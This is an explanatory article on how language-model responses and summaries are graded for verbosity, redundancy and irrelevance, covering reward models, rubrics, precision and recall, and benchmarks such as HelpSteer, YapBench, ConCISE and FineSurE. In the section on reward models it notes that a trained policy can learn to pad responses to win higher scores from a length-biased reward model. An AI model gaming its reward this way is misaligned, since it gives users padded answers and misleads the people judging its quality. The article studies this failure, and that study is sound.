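# Verbosity and irrelevance as grading criteria for language-model responses and summaries

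## How a response is graded, and the two ways its length can be wrong

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. People use these models to answer questions and summarize documents, and anyone who builds or chooses a model needs a way to grade its responses, meaning the text it shows the user, including summaries. A response can be too short because it leaves out something the reader needs, or too long because it includes things the reader doesn't need. The second fault is usually called verbosity or irrelevance.

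In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) illustrate their method with a question about the three most common gases in the Earth's atmosphere. The sample response in their diagram opens with a remark about gravity, names nitrogen and oxygen correctly, and then gives carbon dioxide as the third gas instead of argon. The four-sentence response therefore contains an irrelevant statement, a false one and an omission.

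An answer to the question "What are the three most abundant gases in the atmosphere?" can be too short or too long without saying anything false. An incomplete answer is "Nitrogen and oxygen." The exact answer is "Nitrogen, oxygen and argon." A padded answer is: "The atmosphere is a layer of gases that gravity holds around the Earth. Most of it is nitrogen. Next comes oxygen. Argon is third. In short, the top three are nitrogen, oxygen and argon."

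### Length, verbosity, redundancy and irrelevance

Length is a count of words or of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Anyone can measure it without looking at the request. Verbosity is more words or detail than the request calls for. The sentence about gravity, for example, would be welcome if the request were for a short introduction to the atmosphere. Redundancy is content that repeats what the response has already said, like the last sentence of the padded answer. Irrelevance is content that does not help answer the request, even if it is true and brief.

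A response's length doesn't determine whether it is verbose or irrelevant. "Gravity holds the atmosphere in place" is six words long and true, but useless as an answer to the question about gases. Someone who asks how to taper off a medicine over eight weeks needs eight weeks of doses, and the response may fill a page without a wasted line. A sentence can also be verbose without containing anything redundant or irrelevant, if it uses twenty words to say what five would convey.

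Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025), in *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, inspected 300 responses and sorted their content into six kinds: the minimal answer, helpful additions, explanations, conversational touches (such as an offer of further help), redundant information and irrelevant information. Two of the team then labelled another 500 responses that ten models gave to mostly factual questions. The minimal answer made up about 42 per cent of the text, helpful additions 21 per cent, irrelevant material 18 per cent and explanations 11.5 per cent. The figure for irrelevant material is a poor guide to current models because much of that material came from the Llama 3 and Phi-3 families. One small Phi-3 model averaged more than a thousand tokens on questions whose reference answers averaged fewer than ten.

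The categories are more useful than the percentages, though graders can disagree about how to apply them. For example, a model asked for the capital of France might reply "Paris" and add that the city is a centre of art and culture. Poddar and colleagues classify the addition as helpful information, but a stricter grader would call it irrelevant. The study's two annotators disagreed most about redundancy, particularly where a restatement was mixed with part of the answer.

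Newer models still include too much. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Over-Answer*, took 363 questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow about hardware description languages, which engineers use to specify circuits. They gave each question to one of four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, and asked 19 engineers to judge the response alongside the human answer that the asker had accepted. The engineers found redundancy in 65.7 per cent of the model responses, usually several alternative solutions where one would do, and unneeded background or summaries in 69.1 per cent. The figures for the human answers were 4.4 and 5.8 per cent. The engineers could see which answer came from a model, which may have biased them, but bias is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

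The engineers also judged that 49.0 per cent of the model responses did not fully cover the accepted answer. Since they judged 69.1 per cent to be padded, at least 18 per cent must have been both padded and incomplete. The two faults are therefore not opposite ends of one scale, and cutting or adding words at random will not fix either.

For the same reason, a definition of conciseness needs to be paired with another criterion. *ConCISE* (2025), which proposes an automatic measure, defines conciseness as using the fewest words without sacrificing accuracy. If accuracy means only that every statement is true, "Nitrogen and oxygen" counts as accurate, and as more concise than the exact answer because it is one word shorter.

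### How a preference becomes a score

Much grading of language models begins with people choosing between two responses. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) hired people to pick the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, and collected more than 64,000 such choices. On a subset of the pairs, these labellers agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time.

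Nobody can ask a person about every response a model writes during training. Developers therefore fit a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and a response and produces a score, to the human choices. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives step by step. Write x for the prompt, y₁ and y₂ for two responses, and r for the score. Then

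P(a person prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The chance that a person prefers one response depends only on how far its score exceeds the other's. Equal scores give a 50 per cent chance, a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of two points gives about 88 per cent. Adding ten to every score would change nothing, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ) over all the pairs.

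A recorded choice doesn't include the labeller's reason. Suppose a labeller prefers the padded answer to the incomplete one because it names argon. That pair alone doesn't show that the choice was due to argon and not the unnecessary sentence about gravity. Other pairs may distinguish useful content from padding. If too few do, the reward model can develop length bias, a tendency to score longer responses higher even when they are no better.

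The reward model then serves to train the policy, which is the name for the language model whose behaviour the developers want to change. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores the whole text once, at the end, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The quantity that Stiennon and colleagues maximise is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ].

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy assigns to response y, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the model assigned to it before this stage of training. When the policy makes a response much more likely than it was before, the logarithm grows and R shrinks, by an amount that depends on β. (Averaged over the policy's responses, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) Stiennon and colleagues write that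 the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing into a single way of answering and keeps its responses similar to those the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores can be trusted. Neither term counts needed or unneeded words. If the reward model gives padded responses higher scores, the policy can learn to pad until the penalty outweighs the gain.

An evaluator can also do without a fitted reward model by prompting a language model, called a judge, to grade a response or choose the better of two. Lambert reprints a widely used prompt for comparing two responses. It contains the user's question, both responses and a list of qualities to weigh, including relevance and level of detail. The judge must give a short explanation, then a verdict of A, B or tie. The verdicts over many questions yield a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers one model's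 response to another's.

With comparisons and judges alike, the standard of quality stays largely unstated. A rubric spells it out as a list of weighted criteria, written for one prompt, against which a grader checks the response. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a strong language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt from a reference answer, and had a judge mark each criterion as met (c = 1) or not met (c = 0). With w for the weight of a criterion, the reward is

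r(x, y) = (sum of w × c over all criteria) / (sum of w over all criteria).

Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and criteria about avoiding a common pitfall 0.9. For the question about gases, each gas could be an essential criterion and brevity an optional one. The incomplete answer would then score 2.3/3.3, or 0.70, the padded answer 3.0/3.3, or 0.91, and the exact answer 1. Readers can see which criteria lost points, which they can't do with a reward model's single number. Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the judge read the whole rubric and give one overall rating. That variant trained better policies overall, but its ratings don't show where points were lost.

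### Precision and recall

The two faults can be measured with recall and precision, a much older pair of measures from the study of library and database searching. Recall is the share of all the relevant documents that a search finds, and precision is the share of the documents found that are relevant. Buckland and Gey (1994), in *The relationship between Recall and Precision*, describe them as completeness and purity. The same measures apply to a response if we count statements instead of documents. Recall becomes completeness, the share of the needed content that the response contains, and precision becomes conciseness, the share of the response that is needed content.

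| Answer | Statements | Needed ones among them | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 2 | 2 | 2/3 | 2/2 |
| Padded | 5 | 3 | 3/3 | 3/5 |
| Exact | 3 | 3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| Gravity sentence alone | 1 | 0 | 0/3 | 0/1 |

In the table, the padded answer's closing recap counts as one statement. Counting it as three would lower precision to 3/7, so the score depends on how the text is divided. Wu and colleagues, for instance, split sentences at commas and semicolons before looking for irrelevance.

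Adding text tends to raise recall and lower precision. Suppose a response contains n statements, of which k are needed, and its writer adds m more, of which j are needed. Recall cannot fall, because the original statements remain. Precision changes from k/n to (k + j)/(n + m), which is lower exactly when j/m is smaller than k/n, that is, when the new text has a smaller share of needed statements than the existing text. Adding argon to the incomplete answer does not lower precision. Adding the remark about gravity next lowers it from 3/3 to 3/4, and adding the recap lowers it to 3/5.

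Buckland and Gey show that the trade-off is unavoidable whenever a search does consistently better than picking at random. A competent searcher finds the good documents early, so the remaining ones are worse than those already found. Much the same is true of a competent writer who begins with what matters most. The trade-off can be avoided only if each addition is at least as rich in relevant material as everything before it.

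A search that returns the whole collection has perfect recall, but if 100 of the 1,000 documents are relevant, its precision is one tenth. The right balance between recall and precision depends on who is searching. The online retrieval textbook from Stanford NLP contrasts people browsing the web, who want a first page of good results and care little about the rest, with paralegals and intelligence analysts, who tolerate many irrelevant results to avoid missing a relevant one.

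*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) uses "precision" differently, to mean the share of a response's claims that the supplied information supports. By this definition, a supported remark about gravity doesn't lower the score, even if it is irrelevant. Recall is also hard to measure, because for most open-ended requests nobody can list every claim that an ideal response would contain. The paper adopts a workaround from earlier research, which divides the number of supported claims by a chosen number K and caps the result at 1. This rewards a response for reaching K supported claims, whether or not the reader needed them.

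### Why summaries make the conflict sharp

Summarisation removes part of that difficulty. A faithful summary can only say what is in the source, so a grader can read the source and list the key facts, the information that a good summary should contain. But the source also contains a lot of true, on-topic material that the summary doesn't need, so a model can pad a summary without inventing or repeating anything. Copying the whole source would give perfect recall, just as returning the whole collection does, but it would not be a summary, because a summary is meant to leave most of the source out.

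*LongSumEval* (2026) describes this trade-off in long documents. Revising every summary raised coverage but lowered consistency with the source. The paper's explanation is that a model looking for more to include picks up passages that are in the document but only loosely connected to the point. Revising only the summaries that had scored badly on consistency improved both measures. The parallel with conciseness is loose, because consistency means agreement with the source, but the result matches Buckland and Gey's condition that a poor text can improve on both measures at once, while a good one that gains coverage usually gets worse on the other measure.

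It is often debatable which details a summary could leave out. In one post in Stiennon and colleagues' data, a young man asks for advice before his first date, a trip to the beach. A model trained only to imitate human summaries leaves out that it is his first date. The model trained on human preferences includes this, adds that he is cycling there and feels nervous and excited, and ends with "Thanks!" The thanks is unnecessary, but the cycling is arguably relevant because he is asking what to bring and it limits what he can carry. Stiennon and colleagues treat the target length as an implicit part of the task, because a shorter or longer summary may be better depending on how one wants to trade conciseness against coverage. They kept only posts whose human-written summaries were between 24 and 48 tokens long, and they call the choice of trade-off within that limit arbitrary.

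## How graders are told to recognise verbosity

Stiennon and colleagues could set a target length for summaries of Reddit posts, but most requests don't come with one, so anyone who asks people or models to grade verbosity has to define it. Some guidelines use a descriptive scale, on which graders place a response between terse and lengthy without treating either end as bad. Others use an evaluative criterion, under which graders look for faults, such as content that the reader doesn't need or has already read. The two are easy to confuse because both use the words "concise" and "verbose".

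### Scales that describe length

Researchers at NVIDIA have used one descriptive scale for verbosity in three datasets. For *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), about 200 people rated 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) kept the verbosity scale almost unchanged, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) renumbered it to run from 1 to 5.

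| Score, 0–4 version | Score, 1–5 version | Level | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Succinct | As short as possible, with nothing beyond the request |
| 1 | 2 | Pretty short | Short, but a few words or details could still go |
| 2 | 3 | Average or intermediate | Neither long nor short for this request |
| 3 | 4 | Moderately long | Long, but with room for more before it is fully detailed or rambling |
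| 4 | 5 | Verbose | Very long, wordy or detailed for this request |

Annotators judge length against the request, so two responses of the same length can get different scores. If a user asks a yes-or-no question, "yes" is succinct, while "yes" followed by a restatement of the question and a reason is verbose. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues also told annotators to judge the response as a whole, so a very long list usually counts as verbose even if each item is brief.

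The verbosity score does not measure whether the extra text is any good. Annotators give the top score whether the length comes from repetition or from "rich and insightful detail", and under the HelpSteer2 guidelines a wrong answer can still be succinct. In one example that Wang and colleagues wrote for annotators, the prompt asks for a list of ways to prevent and treat eczema. A response with twenty short items, the last cut off mid-word, gets 4 for verbosity, 4 for coherence and 3 for helpfulness. Another response, which blames eczema on a tainted body and soul and recommends spiritual guidance, gets 1 for verbosity and 1 for helpfulness.

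With summaries too, the less verbose response can be the less helpful one. In an example from the original guidelines, Wang and colleagues ask for a two-sentence summary of a paragraph about blue light from screens. One response copies the paragraph's opening sentence and scores 1 for verbosity and 0 for helpfulness. Another covers the risk to the eyes and why screens emit so much blue light, and scores 2 for verbosity and 4 for helpfulness.

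Keeping description apart from judgement is useful because readers want different things. Wang and colleagues suggest that executives, managers and engineers may want different amounts of detail on the same question. They used their labels to train a model that lets a user request a level of each attribute. Raising the requested verbosity lengthened the model's average response from 422 to 1,125 characters.

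The same verbosity scale has been used both to favour longer responses and to penalise them. When Wang and colleagues tested this model, they requested the maximum verbosity score of 4 by default, as they did for helpfulness and correctness. A year later, the HelpSteer2 team trained reward models to predict all five scores and combined the predictions to choose the better of two responses on the RewardBench benchmark. They searched for the weights that worked best, and the weight for verbosity was negative in both main models, at −0.33 in the larger and −0.4 in the smaller.

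### Criteria that look for a fault

*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) includes a prompt for rating conciseness from 0 to 5, where 5 means that the response makes its point without unnecessary words and 0 means that it is too wordy or includes redundant details. The judge sees only the response, not the request, so it can catch a sentence that repeats an earlier one but not an irrelevant one. For example, a judge can't know that a remark about gravity is irrelevant without seeing that the question was about the three most common gases.

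Some prompts mix the two approaches. In *SAGE* (2025), which presents a simulated user for testing conversational agents, the judge has to say whether a message uses more words than it needs. This question is evaluative, but the judge must answer it using HelpSteer2's descriptive levels, under which rich detail can earn the top score for verbosity. A judge who finds a message long but useful throughout should answer "no" to the question but may still have to give it a 4. The judge must also say how concise the message is, although the highest number marks the least concise message.

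An example in the HelpSteer2 guidelines shows how the approaches can give different results. The prompt gives a paragraph about a pop song and asks whether it contains any religious comments, "Yes or No". One response is "No" and the other is "There are no religious comments in the paragraph." Wang and colleagues label the one-word response 0 for verbosity and the full sentence 2, the middle of the scale, meaning that it is neither long nor short for the request. A grader looking for unneeded words would find seven in the eight-word sentence and call that a fault. The full sentence does score lower for helpfulness, 3 against 4 for "No", but the labels come with no explanation for the difference.

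They can also differ in the opposite direction. The list of eczema treatments is verbose by the descriptive scale, but a reader who wants to see every option might find every item necessary.

The HelpSteer guidelines do include evaluative criteria, but not under verbosity. Redundant or repeated content comes under coherence in all three datasets. Irrelevant content comes under correctness in the first two, so the remark about gravity counts as a problem of correctness even though it is true. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues also gave annotators a box to tick if a response contained any irrelevant content. In HelpSteer3-Preference, they moved the box to coherence and wrote irrelevance into the levels of that scale, so that a small amount lowers the score by one point and a significant amount by two. Because the verbosity column mixes padding with welcome detail, finding padded responses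 in these datasets requires looking at other columns too.

For HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators also chose the better of two responses, and Wang and colleagues told them how much weight to give each score. Verbosity should usually not directly affect the choice, because good responses can be short or long. Annotators should penalise irrelevant detail under coherence and missing information under correctness. If the responses still seem tied, they should slightly prefer the shorter one. The top level of helpfulness also requires a response to contain no unnecessary information, so this choice, too, depends partly on judging what is unnecessary.

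It is hard to tell how closely annotators followed these rules. Wang and colleagues searched the short reasons that annotators wrote for their choices, and found words connected with verbosity, such as "concise", "longer" and "detailed", in 31.2 per cent of them. Some annotators may have written "detailed" to praise a response for being complete, which the rules allow. But length was clearly on their minds more often than a mere tie-breaker would suggest. (How verbosity scores relate to helpfulness scores is a separate matter, which bears on why reward models learn to prefer longer responses.)

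### How well annotators agree

At least three people rated each response in HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues measured their agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic that allows for agreement by chance. In this version, large disagreements count for much more than small ones:

κ = 1 − (average squared gap between two annotators' scores) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

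A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The formula squares the difference between two scores, so a four-point disagreement counts sixteen times as much as a one-point one.

| Attribute | First ratings | After improvements | Final data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 |
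| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 |

Most of the rise for verbosity, from 0.342 to 0.536, came with improvements to the rating process. Wang and colleagues worked with Scale AI, the company that supplied the annotators, to clarify how the guidelines applied to awkward cases. They collected up to five ratings for each response and kept the three that agreed most. At least two people reviewed every annotation, and Scale AI removed the work of annotators who consistently disagreed with the others.

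Better understanding among graders may explain only part of the increase in kappa. Clearer guidelines can bring ratings closer together, but keeping only the closest three of five ratings raises kappa even if no grader has changed their mind. The published figures combine both effects. The researchers and Scale AI discarded about half of all annotations.

The last step raised kappa by 0.012 for verbosity and 0.085 for helpfulness. The smaller gain for verbosity is expected, because in this step Wang and colleagues filtered out disagreement about helpfulness but not about verbosity. They removed responses whose helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, along with the other response to the same prompt.

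The difference between the kappas for verbosity (0.548) and helpfulness (0.791) probably overstates how much harder verbosity is to judge. Kappa compares the annotators' disagreements with those expected by chance, which are small when most scores lie close together. If the average squared difference between two annotators' scores is 0.5, kappa is 0.8 when chance would produce 2.5, but only 0.5 when chance would produce 1. Verbosity scores in HelpSteer2 lie closer together than helpfulness scores, with a standard deviation of 0.76 against 1.27.

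The same caution applies to coherence, the criterion that covers repetition. Its kappa is lower still, but the average coherence score is 3.64 out of 4, so the scores have little room to vary. Even so, Poddar and colleagues' annotators had trouble agreeing on redundancy too, so it would be rash to treat one person's judgment of redundancy as settled.

### Measuring against a shortest sufficient answer

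Instead of asking for an opinion about length, a grader can write down the shortest answer that would do and measure how far a response exceeds it. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, built a benchmark called YapBench in this way. It has 304 English prompts, each with a baseline answer, and the prompts are of three types:

- 60 are unclear or nearly empty, such as "42", "fix this" or a row of smileys. The baseline is a brief request for clarification or an acknowledgement like "OK."
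- 126 are factual questions with one stable answer. For "Who wrote 1984?" the baseline is "George Orwell".
- 118 ask for a single line of code or a single command. For counting the lines in a file, the baseline is the command "wc -l file.txt".

A baseline answer must be correct, clear, and so short that removing anything would make it wrong or unclear. When several short answers met this standard, the team chose the most common one. They revised or dropped prompts when reviewers kept disagreeing about the shortest acceptable answer.

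For a response of L characters and a baseline of B characters, the score is

YapScore = max(0, L − B).

Borisov and colleagues leave out formatting symbols and hidden reasoning, so the score covers only what the user reads. They take the median score for each of the three types of prompt and average the medians to get a model's YapIndex. This gives each type equal weight, even though there are half as many unclear prompts as factual ones. Subtracting the baseline length works better here than dividing by it, because some baselines are very short. In one worked example, the baseline for the freezing point of water is "0", a single character, so a response of 147 characters scores 146. Dividing would give 147 times the baseline, and a few such prompts could dominate an average.

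Borisov and colleagues tested 76 models, some both with and without hidden reasoning. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, had the lowest YapIndex, and GLM-4.5 had the highest, about 63 times as large. The following table shows a selection. The ± figures are half the width of a 95 per cent confidence interval, which the team estimated by repeatedly resampling the prompts.

| Model | YapIndex | Unclear prompts | Factual questions | One-line code |
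|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.7 ± 4.8 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| Kimi K2 (0905) | 44.7 ± 4.8 | 81 | 38.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.8 ± 16.7 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97.0 ± 28.9 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 100.7 ± 22.8 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 226.0 ± 63.1 | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 426.2 ± 61.5 | 234.5 | 303 | 741 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,427 ± 487.2 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 |

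These figures come from the table published in January 2026, so they cover models available at the end of 2025. Borisov and colleagues maintain a live leaderboard for newer ones. Small differences in rank mean little, since the intervals for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 overlap.

The separate columns are more informative than the index. GPT-5 was the briefest model on factual questions, with a median of 8.5 extra characters, but it wrote at length when a prompt was unclear. When the prompt was only "42", Gemini 3 Flash wrote a short essay that mentioned molybdenum, rainbows and the baseball player Jackie Robinson. DeepSeek V3.2 added the most extra text when asked for code.

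Neither a model's age nor its use of hidden reasoning predicts its score well. Across 57 models with known release dates, newer ones tended to write slightly more, with a correlation of 0.21. Switching on reasoning cut DeepSeek V3.2's index from 426 to 215 but raised Qwen-Plus's from 267 to 800.

YapBench covers only prompts for which a short answer is enough, so its scores don't measure whether a model writes too much when someone asks for a lesson, a set of instructions or a carefully worded message. Borisov and colleagues plan to add such tasks as a control, so that the benchmark doesn't reward models for being too brief. Until then, a developer who trains a model to minimise YapScore could make it cut every response short.

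Even on suitable prompts, the score depends only on length. Borisov and colleagues do not check whether responses are correct, because they assume almost any current model can answer such easy questions. The four answers to the question about gases, where the baseline is the exact answer, show what would happen if they were wrong.

| Answer | Characters | YapScore | Gases named |
|---|---|---|---|
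| Incomplete | 20 | 0 | 2 of 3 |
| Exact | 27 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| Gravity sentence alone | 38 | 11 | 0 of 3 |
| Padded | 186 | 159 | 3 of 3 |

The incomplete answer gets the same score as the exact one, and a sentence that names no gas scores far better than the padded answer, which names all three. An empty response would also score a perfect 0. The score also doesn't distinguish between kinds of excess. When asked who discovered penicillin, DeepSeek V3.2 began by praising the question and went on to explain how Howard Florey and Ernst Chain turned Alexander Fleming's discovery into a drug. A user might well enjoy the history and skip the compliment, but each character of either adds the same amount to the score.

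### Measuring how far a response can shrink

Many requests have no obvious shortest answer, so *ConCISE* shortens the response itself and measures how much remains. A language model receives the question and the answer and writes three shorter versions: a summary in new words, a selection of the most relevant sentences from the original, and the original without its non-essential words. A second prompt asks a model whether each version keeps the core meaning and all the named entities, such as dates and places.

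The score is the average share of the words that remains:

ConCISE = (1/3) × ( |AS|/|A| + |ES|/|A| + |RW|/|A| )

Here |A| is the number of words in the answer, and |AS|, |ES| and |RW| are the numbers of words in the summary, the extracted sentences and the pruned text. (The paper describes the last three as differences in length, but that can't be right, because wordy answers would then score higher, contrary to the paper's own results.) If a 100-word answer has a 40-word summary, 50 words of extracted sentences and 60 words of pruned text, it scores 0.5. An answer that none of the three methods can shorten scores 1.

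To test its measure, *ConCISE* took answers to questions about 50 Wikipedia pages and used GPT-4o to rewrite each one with filler and repetition but no new facts. Three people then rated how concise the answers were. The rank correlation between their ratings and the ConCISE scores, where 1 would mean identical order, was between 0.47 and 0.63, depending on which model did the shortening. A judge that gave each answer a conciseness score from 0 to 10 did no better than chance, with a correlation of −0.11. When people picked the more concise of two answers, the ConCISE scores matched their choice in 90 to 94 per cent of cases. A judge asked to make the same choice matched it in only 39 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected by chance.

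Those results are good, but the test was an easy one for this measure. GPT-4o was told to make the rewritten answers notably longer, so a plain word count might also have separated them from the originals, and the paper doesn't compare ConCISE with a word count. GPT-4o was also told not to add new facts, so the test shows that ConCISE can detect repetition and filler, but not that it can detect a true, briefly stated fact that nobody asked for.

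There are reasons to doubt that it could. The second prompt compares each shortened version with the original answer rather than with what the user needs. If the padded answer about gases mentions the Earth, a shortened version must also mention it to pass. And "Gravity holds the atmosphere in place" can hardly be shortened, so it should score close to 1 even though it doesn't answer the question.

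ConCISE can also mark down text that the reader needs. A summary of the plan for coming off a medicine over eight weeks might say only that the dose falls gradually, which is much shorter but useless to the patient. The check might detect that the doses are missing, but the formula has no term for a failed check, so the short summary would still lower the plan's score. *ConCISE*, written by a team at an Australian bank, notes that disclosures required by regulators in finance can look redundant and still be essential.

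*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) uses compression on mathematical proofs, where it is easier to say what the shortened version must keep. A strong reasoning model shortens a proof as far as possible without changing the logical argument, and the team divides the number of words in the original by the number in the shortened version. Only English words count, so a proof doesn't look long merely because it contains many formulas. The team compares two models only on problems that both have solved correctly, because a model that fails to solve a problem often produces a neat-looking proof that is wrong. If the two ratios differ by no more than a tenth of the larger one, the comparison is a tie.

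By this measure, Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs were on average 3.5 times as long as they needed to be, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's were the most concise of those tested. But Petrov and colleagues don't treat conciseness as good in itself. An expert can fill in the missing steps of a compressed proof and may prefer it, while a student may need the sentences that the shortening model removed.

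## Scoring a summary against a list of key facts

Someone has to decide what a summary must keep, and a list of key facts records that decision before grading begins. In a proof, the logical argument already determines what a shorter version must keep.

Older guidelines leave the decision to each annotator. For *SummEval* (2020), three experts and five crowd workers rated summaries of news articles from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Relevance meant selecting the important content, but annotators also had to penalise redundancy and excess information. A low relevance score could therefore mean that a summary left things out, repeated itself or included unnecessary material. The experts seem to have penalised repetition, since systems that repeated more two-word phrases tended to rank lower for relevance (correlation −0.46).

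Annotators differed in how they applied the four criteria. The experts' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a statistic similar to kappa), was only 0.41 in the first round. It rose to 0.71 after a second round, in which they could see one another's scores and reviewed the largest disagreements. The criteria also overlapped. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.70 between experts' rankings of systems for coherence and for relevance, compared with 0.39 for crowd workers. The crowd correlation may be lower because crowd ratings are noisier, but the two groups may also have distinguished the criteria differently.

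*FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) argues that "relevance" and "coherence" are too vague for people or models to grade consistently. It also objects to giving a whole summary one rating, because a 3 out of 5 doesn't show how many sentences are at fault. It replaces the rating with two counts.

### From key facts to two scores

A key fact is a short sentence that states one piece of information and names at most two or three entities, such as people or places. Song and colleagues, for example, list where a runner set off and the month he set off as separate key facts. They prefer lists written by people, but where none exists, they have a language model split a human-written reference summary into at most 16 key facts. Later benchmarks have a model extract the list directly from the source text.

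A language model then receives the key facts and the summary, with its sentences numbered. For each key fact, it answers whether a reader could infer the fact from the summary, and if so, it gives the number of every sentence that supports the fact. Two fractions follow:

completeness = key facts found in the summary / all key facts

conciseness = sentences that support at least one key fact / all sentences in the summary

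Unlike ordinary recall and precision, the two scores use different units: completeness counts facts, while conciseness counts sentences.

The model checks faithfulness to the source separately, using another prompt. It compares each sentence with the source and labels any factual error, and the score is the share of sentences without one. A false sentence can still count as concise. In Song and colleagues' diagram of the method, only one of a summary's three sentences is correct, but two support a key fact.

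Suppose a source has ten key facts and two models summarise it. Summary A covers nine of the facts in fifteen sentences, six of which support no key fact. Summary B covers six facts in five sentences and includes nothing else.

| | Sentences | Sentences with a key fact | Key facts covered | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 15 | 9 | 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Summary B | 5 | 5 | 6 of 10 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

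An editor can see from the scores, and the matches behind them, how to improve each summary. Cutting six particular sentences from A would bring its scores to 0.90 and 1.00, and B needs four more facts. Which summary is better as it stands depends on the reader, and merging the two scores into one number means assuming the reader's preference in advance.

Song and colleagues also show how far a single rating can differ from human judgment. Human annotators found eight of ten key facts in a summary of a crime report, and GPT-4 found seven of them by matching facts to sentences. G-Eval, an earlier method that prompts a language model for a rating from 1 to 5, gave the same summary a 2 for completeness.

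### How UniSumEval built its lists

Song and colleagues tested their method on news. In *UniSumEval*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to nine kinds of text, including medical papers, science fiction, interviews and meetings. They took 25 texts of each kind and had nine language models summarise each text, producing 2,025 summaries. They chose texts on which at least one of the models had made a factual error, so the collection is harder than a random sample.

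Lee and colleagues used GPT-4-turbo to generate up to 20 candidate key facts for each text. Three other models classified each candidate as useful or not useful in a summary, and the researchers dropped those that the majority rejected. Three crowd workers then judged each of the 2,673 remaining candidates for importance, accuracy and relevance to the source. To help them with long texts, software highlighted the 30 per cent of source sentences most similar to the candidate. After the workers' review, 2,509 key facts remained, about eleven per text.

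In other crowd tasks, workers matched key facts to summary sentences by comparing every possible pair for each text, 101,013 in all. Lee and colleagues included questions with known answers, such as an irrelevant statement presented as a key fact, and rejected the work of anyone who got them wrong.

Workers' agreement on whether a candidate was a key fact was 0.88, measured with a statistic suited to cases where nearly all the answers are the same. They rejected only 6 per cent of the candidates. This shows that they found GPT-4-turbo's proposals acceptable, but does not show that they would have written the same list. Because they could only accept or reject candidates, any important fact that GPT-4-turbo had overlooked stayed off the list. Agreement on the matching was lower, with an average alpha of 0.58, ranging from 0.80 for short household tips to 0.41 for medical papers.

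### How closely automatic scores match human ones

Song and colleagues tested several automatic methods on 2,500 news summaries for which people had written the key facts. The table gives the correlation between each method's scores and the human scores.

| Method | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with a reference summary (ROUGE-1) | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| G-Eval, asked about each criterion | 0.30 | 0.28 |
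| G-Eval, also given the human key facts | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| FineSurE with key facts made by GPT-4 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| FineSurE with human key facts | 0.69 | 0.51 |

The list of key facts accounts for most of the improvement over a plain rating. Giving G-Eval the list raised its correlation for completeness from 0.30 to 0.55, and matching fact by fact added another 0.14. For conciseness, the list added 0.17 and the matching 0.05. Matching also made the scores more repeatable. For conciseness, agreement across three runs was 0.91 with FineSurE, compared with 0.76 with G-Eval.

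But the human scores in this test are calculated from the same list with the same formulas. For conciseness, three annotators marked whether each sentence supported a key fact. The correlations therefore measure how well GPT-4 does the annotators' matching task, not whether readers would find a high-scoring summary concise.

Conciseness scores are also harder to reproduce than completeness scores. Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4-turbo to rate summaries from 1 to 5 on each criterion, without key facts. Across the nine kinds of text, the correlation between its ratings and the human scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.68 for completeness, but from 0.02 to 0.49 for conciseness. Part of the reason may be that a single wrong decision can change the conciseness score more. In a four-sentence summary, misjudging one sentence changes conciseness by 25 points, while misjudging one of ten key facts changes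 completeness by 10.

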